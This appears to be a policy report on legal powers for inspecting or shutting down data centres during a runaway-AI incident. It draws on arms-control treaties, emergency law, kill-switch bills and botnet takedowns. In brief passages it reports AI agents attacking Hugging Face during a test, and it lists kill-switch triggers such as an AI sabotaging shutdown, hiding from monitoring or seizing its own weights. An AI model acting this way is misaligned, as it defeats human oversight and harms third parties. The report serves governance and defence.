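Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team lands. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the state then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the edge of the site. If the two sides disagree about where the edge is, they can negotiate for another 72 hours. The state must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their landing, so a government that got the shortest notice and used every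 delay could keep them out of the buildings until five days after it was notified. For most sites the state has already declared, the boundary is settled beforehand and the longest delay falls to about 39 hours. The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

While they wait outside, the inspectors can take air and soil samples and watch the exits. They may check departing goods vehicles, but not people on foot or in private cars.

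Once the inspectors are inside, "managed access" rules require the inspected state to answer their question but let it protect unrelated secrets. The state can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present, so that the results don't reveal a company's recipe. It can also have the inspectors pick some buildings at random or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a sensitive room.

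In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is irrelevant, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting the inspectors look in from the doorway. It may not use managed access to hide a breach. The Director-General keeps nationals of the accusing and accused states off the team. The accuser can propose an observer. The accused state may refuse, but the final report records the refusal.

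The inspectors report what they found and how well the state cooperated, and the Executive Council considers what to do next. The inspectors cannot close a plant or take away its chemicals.

No member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation still prepares for one, and in May 2025 it sent 13 inspectors to Slovakia to practise with live chemical agents. However, 51 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given no information about which radio frequencies a team could use.

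The OPCW has investigated chemical attacks in Syria, Britain, Malaysia and elsewhere by routes other than challenge inspection. In July 2025 Ukraine asked it to investigate alleged Russian use of chemical weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reported. By March 2026 the OPCW had committed to giving technical help to a Ukrainian-led effort, according to the UK Government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Ukraine wanted investigators to come, so the case offers little evidence of how a challenge inspection would work in a country that opposed it.

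### North Korea turns away a special inspection

The IAEA also checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each state declares its material, and inspectors visit agreed places. In a special inspection, they ask for more information or for access to other places. The agency can call for one without an accusation if it judges that a state's information, including its explanations, is not good enough for the agency to do its job.

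The IAEA first consults the state, with no fixed deadline. If the state does not agree, the agency's 35-member board can declare access "essential and urgent", and the state must then act without delay. If it still refuses, the board can report the state to the Security Council.

The IAEA had attempted only two special inspections by 2010, according to *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* by Heinonen (2010), who had run the agency's inspection department. The first was in Romania in 1992, where the new government wanted the agency to examine secret plutonium experiments carried out under the communist dictatorship. That inspection took about four months and caused no trouble. The second was in North Korea.

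North Korea had declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples pointed to several operations and to undeclared plutonium. In a statement to the Security Council, the IAEA (1993) compared the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". Satellite pictures from a third party strongly suggested that one building had a hidden lower floor for nuclear waste. When two officials visited that building in September 1992, their hosts had told them it had one storey. At a second site, someone was burying what looked like a waste store and planting trees over it.

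The agency first asked informally for a visit, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept, but the request failed. On 9 February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection of both sites. Six days later North Korea refused, insisting that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear material. On 25 February the board called the access essential and urgent. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which its agreement with the agency was based.

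On 1 April, 51 days after the formal demand, the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of that agreement. On 11 May the Security Council called on the country to comply (United Nations, *Note by the Secretary-General*, 1993), but imposed no penalty. By December, after months without any inspection in the country, the IAEA was reporting that its checks had deteriorated further. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze of North Korea's plutonium programme. The freeze collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

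The agency had a legal right of access, good evidence and its board's support, but its inspectors still did not get in. Its demand for access did turn a technical puzzle into an official finding that other governments could act on. However, those governments took months to act, and an AI incident might be over in a day.

The IAEA remained reluctant to demand special inspections. In the early 1990s its board had decided that they should happen "in rare occasions only", and Heinonen complained that some people took this to mean never. He wanted one in Syria, where a reported Israeli air strike had destroyed a suspected reactor in 2007. The IAEA did not demand one, but its board still reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011.

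Iran has shown that a state can also refuse ordinary inspections. The IAEA lost access to Iran's main nuclear sites when Israel and the United States bombed some of them in June 2025. On 9 September 2026 its board voted 23 to three to refer Iran to the Security Council (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto sanctions. Two months later the inspectors had seen only the power plant at Bushehr (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

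### How a treaty promise reaches a private site

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the convention alone gives an inspector no right to enter a chemical company's site. The state has to legally require the company to admit inspectors.

Australia implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention with an act that provides for challenge inspections, managed access and warrants, including warrants obtained by telephone (Australian Government, 1994). The act also makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment. The US Congress passed a similar act in 1998, and the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) proposed rules on inspections, samples and record keeping. An American company may still refuse to let inspectors in, and the government then needs a judge's warrant, based on probable cause, to carry out a challenge inspection.

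Advance consent works in two steps. The host state agrees with other states to open its territory, and its domestic law overrides any objection from the site's owner. The police can enforce access if the owner refuses on the day, but if the state itself refuses, the other members have a legal complaint and no way to enter the site.

A legislature can also weaken the promise of access when it writes a treaty into national law. The American act lets the president refuse any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception. It lets a state protect its security through managed access, for example by covering sensitive items, but the state must still let the team in. If a president refused an inspection on these grounds, the United States would be in breach of the convention, but the guards at the site would follow American law. Any AI treaty that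 depended on the United States would face the same risk, and the companies subject to inspection would have a strong interest in asking for the same exception.

The convention itself makes a smaller concession. It requires a state to give as much access as its constitution permits, "taking into account" rules on property and searches. A government could cite those rules, perhaps rightly, to delay a team.

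A state can take back its consent by leaving the treaty, but it must give 90 days' notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention and three months' under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 1993, the IAEA told North Korea that its duties continued until its withdrawal took effect. A notice period of that length would outlast most AI emergencies, so a host state could not lawfully withdraw its consent partway through one, though it could still violate the treaty.

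### A wreck on the high seas

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto the Seven Stones reef, between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The ship flew the Liberian flag and the reef was outside Britain's territorial waters, so it was unclear what Britain could lawfully do to the ship as the oil drifted towards British beaches. Ten days after the grounding, once salvage had failed and the ship had broken up, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil.

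The Torrey Canyon oil spill raised the question of whether a coastal state has a right to intervene beyond its own waters, as Emanuelli explains in *The Right of Intervention of Coastal States on the High Seas*. Governments responded with a convention in 1969. Martínez Gutiérrez's *Nairobi Convention* attributes the new treaty to the wreck's position, where measures were necessary but coastal states needed a treaty to give them the power to act.

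The *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, as reproduced by Université Laval, applies when an accident at sea creates "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution to a state's coast or related interests, such as fishing and tourism, and major harm is likely. The threatened state decides for itself whether these conditions are met. It needs no permission from the owner, the flag state or any international body.

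The coastal state must first consult the flag state and any other affected states, tell the owners and other interested parties what it plans to do, and consider their views. It may also consult an independent expert from the UN shipping agency's list. In "extreme urgency" it can act without taking these steps, but it must promptly tell everyone concerned afterwards. Throughout, it must do its best to avoid risking lives.

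The state's measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage. The convention bases proportionality on factors that an official could assess in an emergency: how severe and likely the damage is if nobody acts, how likely the measure is to work, and how much harm the measure itself will do. The state must stop as soon as the danger is over, and it must pay for any damage caused by going further than was reasonably necessary. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to conciliation and then to arbitration, and the state cannot insist that the owner try its courts first.

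The convention does not cover warships or other state ships on non-commercial service. It entered into force in 1975, and a protocol later extended it to dangerous substances other than oil, according to the IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*. States seem to have invoked it rarely, which is not very surprising because most owners of a sinking ship want help, and many wrecks end up in territorial waters, where the coastal state has wider powers.

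### Iraq after the 1991 war

The Security Council went much further in April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms, required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles within 15 days and let a new UN commission, UNSCOM, supervise their destruction. The IAEA had the same role for Iraq's nuclear programme. Sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. Iraq accepted within days, but its consent was mostly nominal, since a defeated country under sanctions had little choice.

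The UN inspectors in Iraq could arrive without notice, go anywhere and destroy what they found. Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. The Security Council responded with Resolution 707, which demanded unrestricted access. In September another team refused to hand back documents about the nuclear programme. Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days, but it kept the documents.

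Despite this, UNSCOM was effective for years. It supervised the destruction of 48 missiles and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, far more than the coalition's bombers had destroyed. But it lost much of its standing in 1999, when newspapers reported that American intelligence had used its work to spy on Iraq.

Iraq ended its cooperation with UN weapons inspectors in 1998. The inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed the country that December. The Security Council created a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, in 1999, but Iraq kept it out for almost three years. Iraq admitted the inspectors in late 2002, after Resolution 1441 offered it a "final opportunity" to comply and American troops began to gather in the region. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003,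 and their own search also found none.

UN weapons inspectors in Iraq drew their legal powers from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, but they got in when Iraq feared the consequences of refusing. As that fear faded in the late 1990s, their access shrank, although their legal powers remained as wide as before.

### What the World Health Organization can do with a rumour

The WHO works under much weaker rules, the International Health Regulations. It has no right to enter a country, but it can take unofficial reports from newspapers, doctors or anyone else and ask the government concerned to confirm them. The government should send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down the WHO's help, the WHO may share what it knows with other states when the risk justifies it.

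On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China. It asked China about them on 1 January and received information on 3 January. WHO staff from the region paid a short visit to Wuhan later that month, but a full international mission did not begin work in China until 16 February, nearly seven weeks after the first reports.

That gap would matter less for AI, because a good warning can be enough for others to cut an agent off. When Hugging Face was looking for its intruder in July 2026, an international office with the right to use unofficial reports could have collected traces of the intrusion, asked AI companies and governments about them, and expected an answer within a day. OpenAI might at first have answered wrongly in good faith, but its staff would have had a reason to search days earlier.

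### Which of these would work at a data centre?

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | What outsiders may do | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | A member suspects a breach | The accusing state, unless 31 of 41 Council members object | 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours to get inside | Look, ask, take samples | None by July 2025 |
| IAEA special inspection | The state's information is inadequate | The IAEA, with its board's support | No fixed deadline | Look and take samples in extra places | Romania agreed in 1992; North Korea refused in 1993 |
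| High-seas intervention | Grave and imminent danger of major pollution | The threatened coastal state | At once, if extremely urgent | Any necessary and proportionate measure | Apparently rare |
| Iraq inspections | The Security Council's ceasefire terms | The Council and its inspectors | No notice | Search, destroy, monitor | 1991–1998 and 2002–2003 |
| WHO health regulations | A report from any source | The WHO asks; the state decides on entry | First reply within 24 hours | Ask, warn others, offer help | Regular |

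The chemical weapons model applies to places like data centres, which usually belong to a company and are in the territory of a state that could promise access. Its right to inspect undeclared sites would cover an unknown tenant on rented machines, and its voting rule would stop the operator's government from blocking a request with the help of a few allies.

The timetable for chemical inspections is far too slow to contain an AI agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only hours, while a chemical inspector could still be negotiating the site's boundary on the fourth day. States could save most of that time by registering large data centres beforehand and agreeing on the boundaries and entry rules for each one, but the remaining 39 hours would still be too long. It would be more useful to require the host state to isolate the suspected machines within an hour or two of a request,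 and to send inspectors afterwards to check that it had. Inspectors who arrive after two days can also still save evidence.

Managed access also needs changes. If a chemical plant logs off its computers, inspectors can still wipe a surface and test it for nerve gas, but in a data centre nearly everything they need to see is on the computers. The better precedent is the rule that limits a chemical test to the presence or absence of listed substances. An AI team could bring a program that searches the logs for one network address or one model file and reports only whether it found a match, so the operator could keep its weights and its customers' data private. Both sides would have to trust the program, and it would miss anything an agent had deleted from the logs.

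Monitoring the exits would be even harder at an AI site. People can send a model's weights over a network or carry them out on a small drive, and chemical weapons inspectors may not search people leaving a site. An AI agreement would have to let the team monitor the site's network connections from the moment notice is given. The host state could arrange this with internet carriers before the team arrives.

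An AI treaty could borrow the IAEA's right to act on its own evidence. A victim's government may hesitate to accuse a powerful country, but a technical body could ask for access because the records are inconsistent. However, the IAEA could detect the mismatch in North Korea's figures only because North Korea had given it figures to check. An AI body would need comparable records, such as a register of large computing sites and who rents them.

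The high-seas convention cannot be applied directly to data centres, because they stand on some state's territory. A data centre on a ship would be a closer fit, but the convention covers only pollution. A host state could still accept the convention's decision rules by treaty for foreign requests to disconnect machines on its soil. Those rules let the threatened state act first when waiting would be disastrous, give it a short list of things to weigh, and make it pay compensation if it goes too far. The host state might want wider compensation, because under the 1969 convention an owner gets nothing for damage that was reasonably necessary, and a hospital that lost its computer service to a justified shutdown would have done nothing wrong.

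Planners should not count on getting the powers that inspectors had in Iraq. Those powers were the strongest of the four regimes, but they followed Iraq's military defeat, and the states with the largest AI companies have vetoes in the UN Security Council. The spying scandal in Iraq is still a useful warning, because inspectors in a data centre would be close to material that intelligence services want, and one proven theft could end a host state's cooperation for years.

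### Is a power that nobody uses worth having?

Nobody used the challenge inspection in its first 28 years, so its value is open to question. Its defenders can argue that it may deter violations, because a government that knows inspectors could arrive at any factory with 12 hours' notice has a reason not to build a secret one. If deterrence worked perfectly, there would be no inspections on record.

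The record would look the same if states were afraid to ask for inspections, and there is some evidence that they are. The United States has for years accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme but has never requested a challenge inspection. A request might reveal intelligence sources, invite a retaliatory request, or embarrass the accuser if the inspectors found nothing. The threat of inspection has little force against a state that expects nobody to request one. It may well work better on smaller countries and private companies, which have more to lose from an inspection.

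For AI, deterrence would serve a narrower purpose. It could discourage the operator and the host state from hiding a control incident or slowing the response, but it cannot prevent the incident itself, because the operator did not want it and the agent is unlikely to take treaties into account. A company that expects inspectors to read its logs anyway has less to gain from silence, and its government would find it easier to make the company cooperate than to receive a foreign team.

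That only works if people believe the team would come. The missing entry points and radio frequencies suggest that preparations are neglected when a power is never used, even if the inspectors keep training. An AI arrangement could avoid some of this by using its powers routinely, with practice visits to real data centres every year and small inspections after minor incidents. A request would then look less like an accusation, and governments might be less reluctant to make one after a serious incident.

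## When may a state override an operator on its own territory?

A state may override an operator on its own territory whenever its law allows it. No other government has to agree, which makes this the simplest legal route for an outside team. But as of December 2026, the main jurisdictions' AI-specific powers are either slow to use or still only proposed in bills. A government trying to stop a runaway agent within hours would mostly have to rely on older laws about networks and national emergencies.

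### Foreign experts as helpers

Foreign specialists can join the host state's officers on site if the law lets officers bring helpers. Under England's Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a search warrant can authorise other people to accompany the police. These people can search and seize as the police do, but only while an officer is present and supervising them. American federal law also lets an officer executing a search warrant call on others for help. Neither law sets a nationality requirement, so a Japanese engineer could in principle copy logs in a London data centre under a constable's supervision.

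A search warrant usually requires a suspected crime, and it does not let anyone switch off a machine. Hacking offences generally require a person who meant to get in without permission, and there may be no such person if an AI agent broke in without instructions. For an AI emergency, the government therefore needs a power it can use when there is danger, even if no one is suspected of a crime.

Governments may also restrict what foreigners can see. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States, so a visiting expert might need a licence. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American labs had tested them, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan,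 says his government has since worked with the White House to keep its access. Other countries should not count on a quick invitation during an emergency when even a close ally can have difficulty getting access for routine tests.

### The European Union can take a model off the market

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the company that provides a model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, for example through the interface that customers' programs use or by examining the source code. Article 93 lets it request that the company follow the rules, reduce a systemic risk (one that could cause harm on a large scale), or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover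 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Any of these articles would be hard to use within hours. The Commission has to consult a board of member states before an evaluation, and it normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before a decision. In an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. Withdrawing the model is the harshest measure, but it may be the fastest. The Commission can tell a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, while Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawal. A court would still expect evidence that such a drastic step was necessary.

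Even a fast order might not stop a model from running. Withdrawing the model keeps customers from getting it, but the company could still run it in its own laboratory. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. None of the three articles lets the Commission enter a data centre or disconnect a machine.

A company can challenge a Commission order in the EU's General Court, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court suspends it. It can get compensation only if the Commission has seriously broken the law. Under Article 92, the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. They must be competent and independent of AI providers, but need not be EU citizens. They could study the model for the Commission, but not shut it down.

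National authorities in the EU have another, possibly quicker tool in the NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law that covers large cloud providers and data centres. It requires member states to let their authorities give these companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. The authorities can skip the usual hearing if it would delay an immediate response, and authorities from several member states can act together. But the directive mainly protects the companies' own services, so it is unclear whether an authority could use it to make a cloud provider disconnect a customer whose agent was attacking someone else.

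### Britain debates a kill switch

The broadest British power already in force comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, for instance by disrupting health services or the energy supply. A senior minister can make them alone if the normal procedure would cause serious delay. The regulations can authorise officials to confiscate property, with or without compensation. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Ministers could probably shut down a data centre this way, but they would first have to conclude that ordinary laws were too slow or too weak. The government did not use the act's emergency powers even during the Covid pandemic.

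Some MPs want a power made specifically for AI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed one in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under Britain's cybersecurity rules. Eleven other MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale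 harm to human life.

The minister could act without asking a judge, but would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install shutdown equipment, give the minister a secure way to reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. If a data centre failed to comply, the minister or "a person designated by the Secretary of State" could close the premises and turn off the systems. That wording does not exclude a foreign specialist. The operator could go to the High Court afterwards, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

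The amendment apparently did not survive in the Commons, since the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September 2026. He called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if they were still available or being developed elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays this argument from the BBC.

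On 19 October the government proposed its own clause on AI incidents. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, says the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their models, and punish those that refuse. A foreign developer could come under the Bill through its customers. For example, it could count as a critical supplier if a British energy company used its model.

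Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes the clause more narrowly, as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked what sort of incident the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might need to answer by letter. Neither Smith nor Miller describes a power to switch anything off. Even if the clause applies to foreign companies, a British inspector would still need the host state's permission to work in a data centre abroad.

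The British government's plans would also limit foreign information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A British regulator might therefore be unable to show its evidence to a team member from Japan, Singapore or India.

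The Bill does contain a quicker, less noticed power. As introduced, it lets the Technology Secretary tell regulators and regulated companies to take specific, proportionate measures against a credible cyber threat to national security. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) gives the example of separating a high-risk network from the rest. Ministers might be able to use this power to have a data centre isolate one customer's machines. The Bill covers standalone data centres of at least 1 megawatt and companies' private ones of at least 10 megawatts, even if the operator is foreign, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

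None of this is law yet. The Commons passed the Bill on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee examined it on 1 and 3 September, as the list of stages in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

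### The American bill and older emergency powers

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow, restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident", according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count.

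The secretary would act through the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and could later go to a federal appeals court in Washington, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The bill does not appear to provide for compensation or foreign helpers.

The company itself would carry out the order. Officials could inspect the site to check that it had obeyed, but they would have no direct access to its servers. The fine for disobeying could be up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the fine could be more than 14 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. That would give an operator that wanted to keep its system running a strong reason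 to comply. But a fine cannot help an operator that has already tried to stop its system and failed. The revenue threshold also excludes a small operator who runs a free model on rented machines.

In September the bill was still at a very early stage, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Until Congress passes something like it, a president would have to stretch laws written for other purposes. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close "wire communication" facilities during a war or threat of war, with fair compensation for the owners. In a 2010 debate about cyberattacks, a Senate committee argued that the section already allowed a president to shut down networks. But an American company's runaway agent is not a threat of war, and a court might not accept that a data centre is a wire communication facility.

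The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings with foreigners if the threat comes largely from abroad. The president could use it against a foreign tenant in an American data centre, but probably not against an American company such as OpenAI. If the president acted without authority from a statute, the company could cite the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War.

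The government can also influence companies without a shutdown law. It temporarily restricted the public release of Anthropic's models because of their cyber capabilities, according to Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation*, although the legal basis is unclear. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident* reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 allowing the government to assess the most advanced systems before their release. The accord he signed with six technology companies in September concerns internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to override an operator.

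### China can restrict the network

China has several broad powers that could apply to an AI incident. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major security incident, if the State Council, the country's cabinet, approves. Under rules from 2023, regulators can order a company to suspend a generative AI service and can have foreign services blocked. The Emergency Response Law lets governments requisition private property in an emergency, but they must return it afterwards and compensate the owner for damage or loss.

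China's revised national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI among the risks the country should prepare for. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Neither the plan nor Xi's statement sets a threshold at which officials must order a shutdown, so foreign governments cannot easily predict what China would do. China could probably act very quickly once its leaders had decided.

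A company can sue the authorities afterwards, but a lawsuit does not normally suspend the measure, and few companies would expect to win against a decision that the State Council had approved. The Emergency Response Law also has a general provision for cooperation with foreign governments, which allows China to invite foreign experts but does not oblige it to. In 2003, the WHO's SARS specialists waited weeks for access to Guangdong.

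### The powers compared

| Power | Status | Trigger | Who decides | Court review | Compensation | Foreign personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | A breach of the rules or a systemic risk | European Commission | Afterwards | Only for a serious breach of law | May help evaluate the model |
| EU NIS2 instructions | In force through national laws | An incident at a cloud provider or data centre | National authority | Afterwards | Depends on national law | Officials from other EU states |
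| UK Civil Contingencies Act | In force | Threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security | The government, or one senior minister if urgent | Afterwards | Depends on the regulations | Anyone the regulations name |
| UK Sobel amendment | Proposal only | Catastrophic risk to which AI contributed | Secretary of State | Afterwards | High Court may order it | Anyone the minister designates |
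| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | A listed loss of control, or 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Secretary of homeland security | Afterwards | Apparently none | Apparently no provision |
| US Communications Act, section 706 | In force | War or threat of war | President | Afterwards | Yes | No provision |
| China's network restrictions | In force | Major security incident | State Council | Afterwards, with little prospect of success | Mainly for requisitioned property | By invitation |

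The table leaves out the British government's October clause, because it concerns investigation, and the national security directions in the Bill.

### Most AI-specific powers would miss a test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a test, and one of the two models behind them was unreleased. Anadolu Agency doubts that the incident would have triggered the AI Kill Switch Act, because the Act generally covers dangerous behaviour outside structured testing. The EU's power is to withdraw a model from the market. Sobel's amendment applies only to AI that people in Britain or providers of essential services can already use.

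Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and supports the amendment, argued in a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly that the amendment would also help if someone were developing a dangerous "super-intelligent" AI on British soil. The amendment does require shutdown equipment at data centres that train AI. But a system still in training would not be available to the public, so it would not seem to meet the conditions for a shutdown.

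Legislators have a good reason to exempt tests. Researchers have to provoke bad behaviour to learn how to prevent it, and a law that treated every alarming result as an emergency would discourage that research. But the exemption makes sense only while the test stays contained, so it could end as soon as an agent reaches a computer that belongs to someone outside the test. That rule would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare cases and still let researchers provoke bad behaviour in contained tests.

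### Objections to a shutdown power

A shutdown could hurt more people than the agent would. Mondaq points out that an outage at a data centre serving banks or large cloud companies would spread far beyond the site. Sobel's amendment lets the minister shut down a whole data centre without trying a milder measure first. The American bill is more careful and would require an order to be proportionate. An order might therefore disable one capability or limit access, and the developer might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Backups often fail when first needed, so a good law would combine the American bill's graded orders with the regular exercises in Sobel's amendment.

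Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a government would be "very unlikely" to use such a power fast enough and far more likely to misuse it. He is probably right about speed in a case like Hugging Face, where nobody knew whose agents were responsible. Misuse is also a danger, because a minister might call a rival country's chatbot, or one that embarrasses the government, a security threat. Supporters can point to the listed triggers and the right to go to court, but all these checks come after the shutdown, when customers may have left for good.

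Asking a judge first would be safer but could take hours. An AI law could allow warrants by telephone, as Australia's chemical weapons law does. If that was too slow, the minister could order an isolation immediately, and the order would lapse after two days unless a judge confirmed it. Sobel's amendment has no such time limit.

Thierer also worries that companies would do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. That is a fair objection to detailed safety standards, but a weaker one to requiring that companies be able to turn a model off, since a company that meets this requirement is still free to make the model safer.

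Another worry is that the power would deter investment. Companies have committed £45 billion to British data centres since July 2024, by Mondaq's count, and some of that money could go elsewhere. Smith cites research by a governance centre which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But Britain had no AI shutdown power at the time, so those delays are weak evidence of the effect of one. Reason compares the bill to the years of approvals and paperwork that it blames for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. An emergency power would be different because, unless ministers used it often, its main effect on companies would be the cost of shutdown equipment and exercises.

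The British government's objection that dangerous models may run abroad is harder to answer. Smith writes that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. If such a model runs in Virginia, a British minister can do little more than block British users, while an American order could cut off a model that British hospitals rely on. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, told ITPro that a domestic kill switch "only solves half the problem" for this reason, although his company would gain if British customers left its American competitors.

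But the objection concerns the danger from people in Britain using a foreign model. It does not apply to an agent that runs on rented machines in Britain and attacks a hospital in another country. In that case, only the British government could order the machines shut down, and the hospital's government would depend on Britain having a law that let it do so quickly.

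## How have authorities cleaned up computers across borders without asking the owners?

Police have several times disabled malicious programs on thousands of privately owned computers in many countries, and most owners found out afterwards, if at all. In the best-organised cases, each country acted on its own territory, under its own law, and on a jointly agreed schedule. These operations are the closest working precedent for an AI response team, but most took months to prepare, and the programs could not adapt to the police action.

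### How police use a botnet's own controls

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers. Criminals plant a malicious program on each one, usually without the owner noticing, and the program regularly contacts a control server for instructions and updates. Even a huge botnet may depend on fairly few of these servers, so the police target the servers first.

Investigators trace each server to a country, and police there seize it or quietly take it over. They may also have a registry redirect the web names that the program looks up, so that infected computers contact a police machine instead. This cuts the criminals off, but the program stays on every infected computer, and the criminals may be able to reach it again. In some operations the police therefore use the same channel to send one last instruction or update that makes the program stop or delete itself. The program accepts it because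 it comes from the usual source.

If a botnet cleanup were an AI incident, the owners of the infected computers would be the affected parties and the criminals would be the operator. The police don't ask either group for permission. A court order replaces the owner's permission, at least in the country whose court issued it.

### Emotet

Criminals used Emotet to break into computers and install other malicious programs, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nextgov's *Justice Notches Major Win with Global Botnet Takedown* (2021) puts the number of infected computers at 1.6 million between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, only 45,000 of them in the United States. In January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of Emotet's servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most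 dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, ran the international side with Europol, the EU's police agency.

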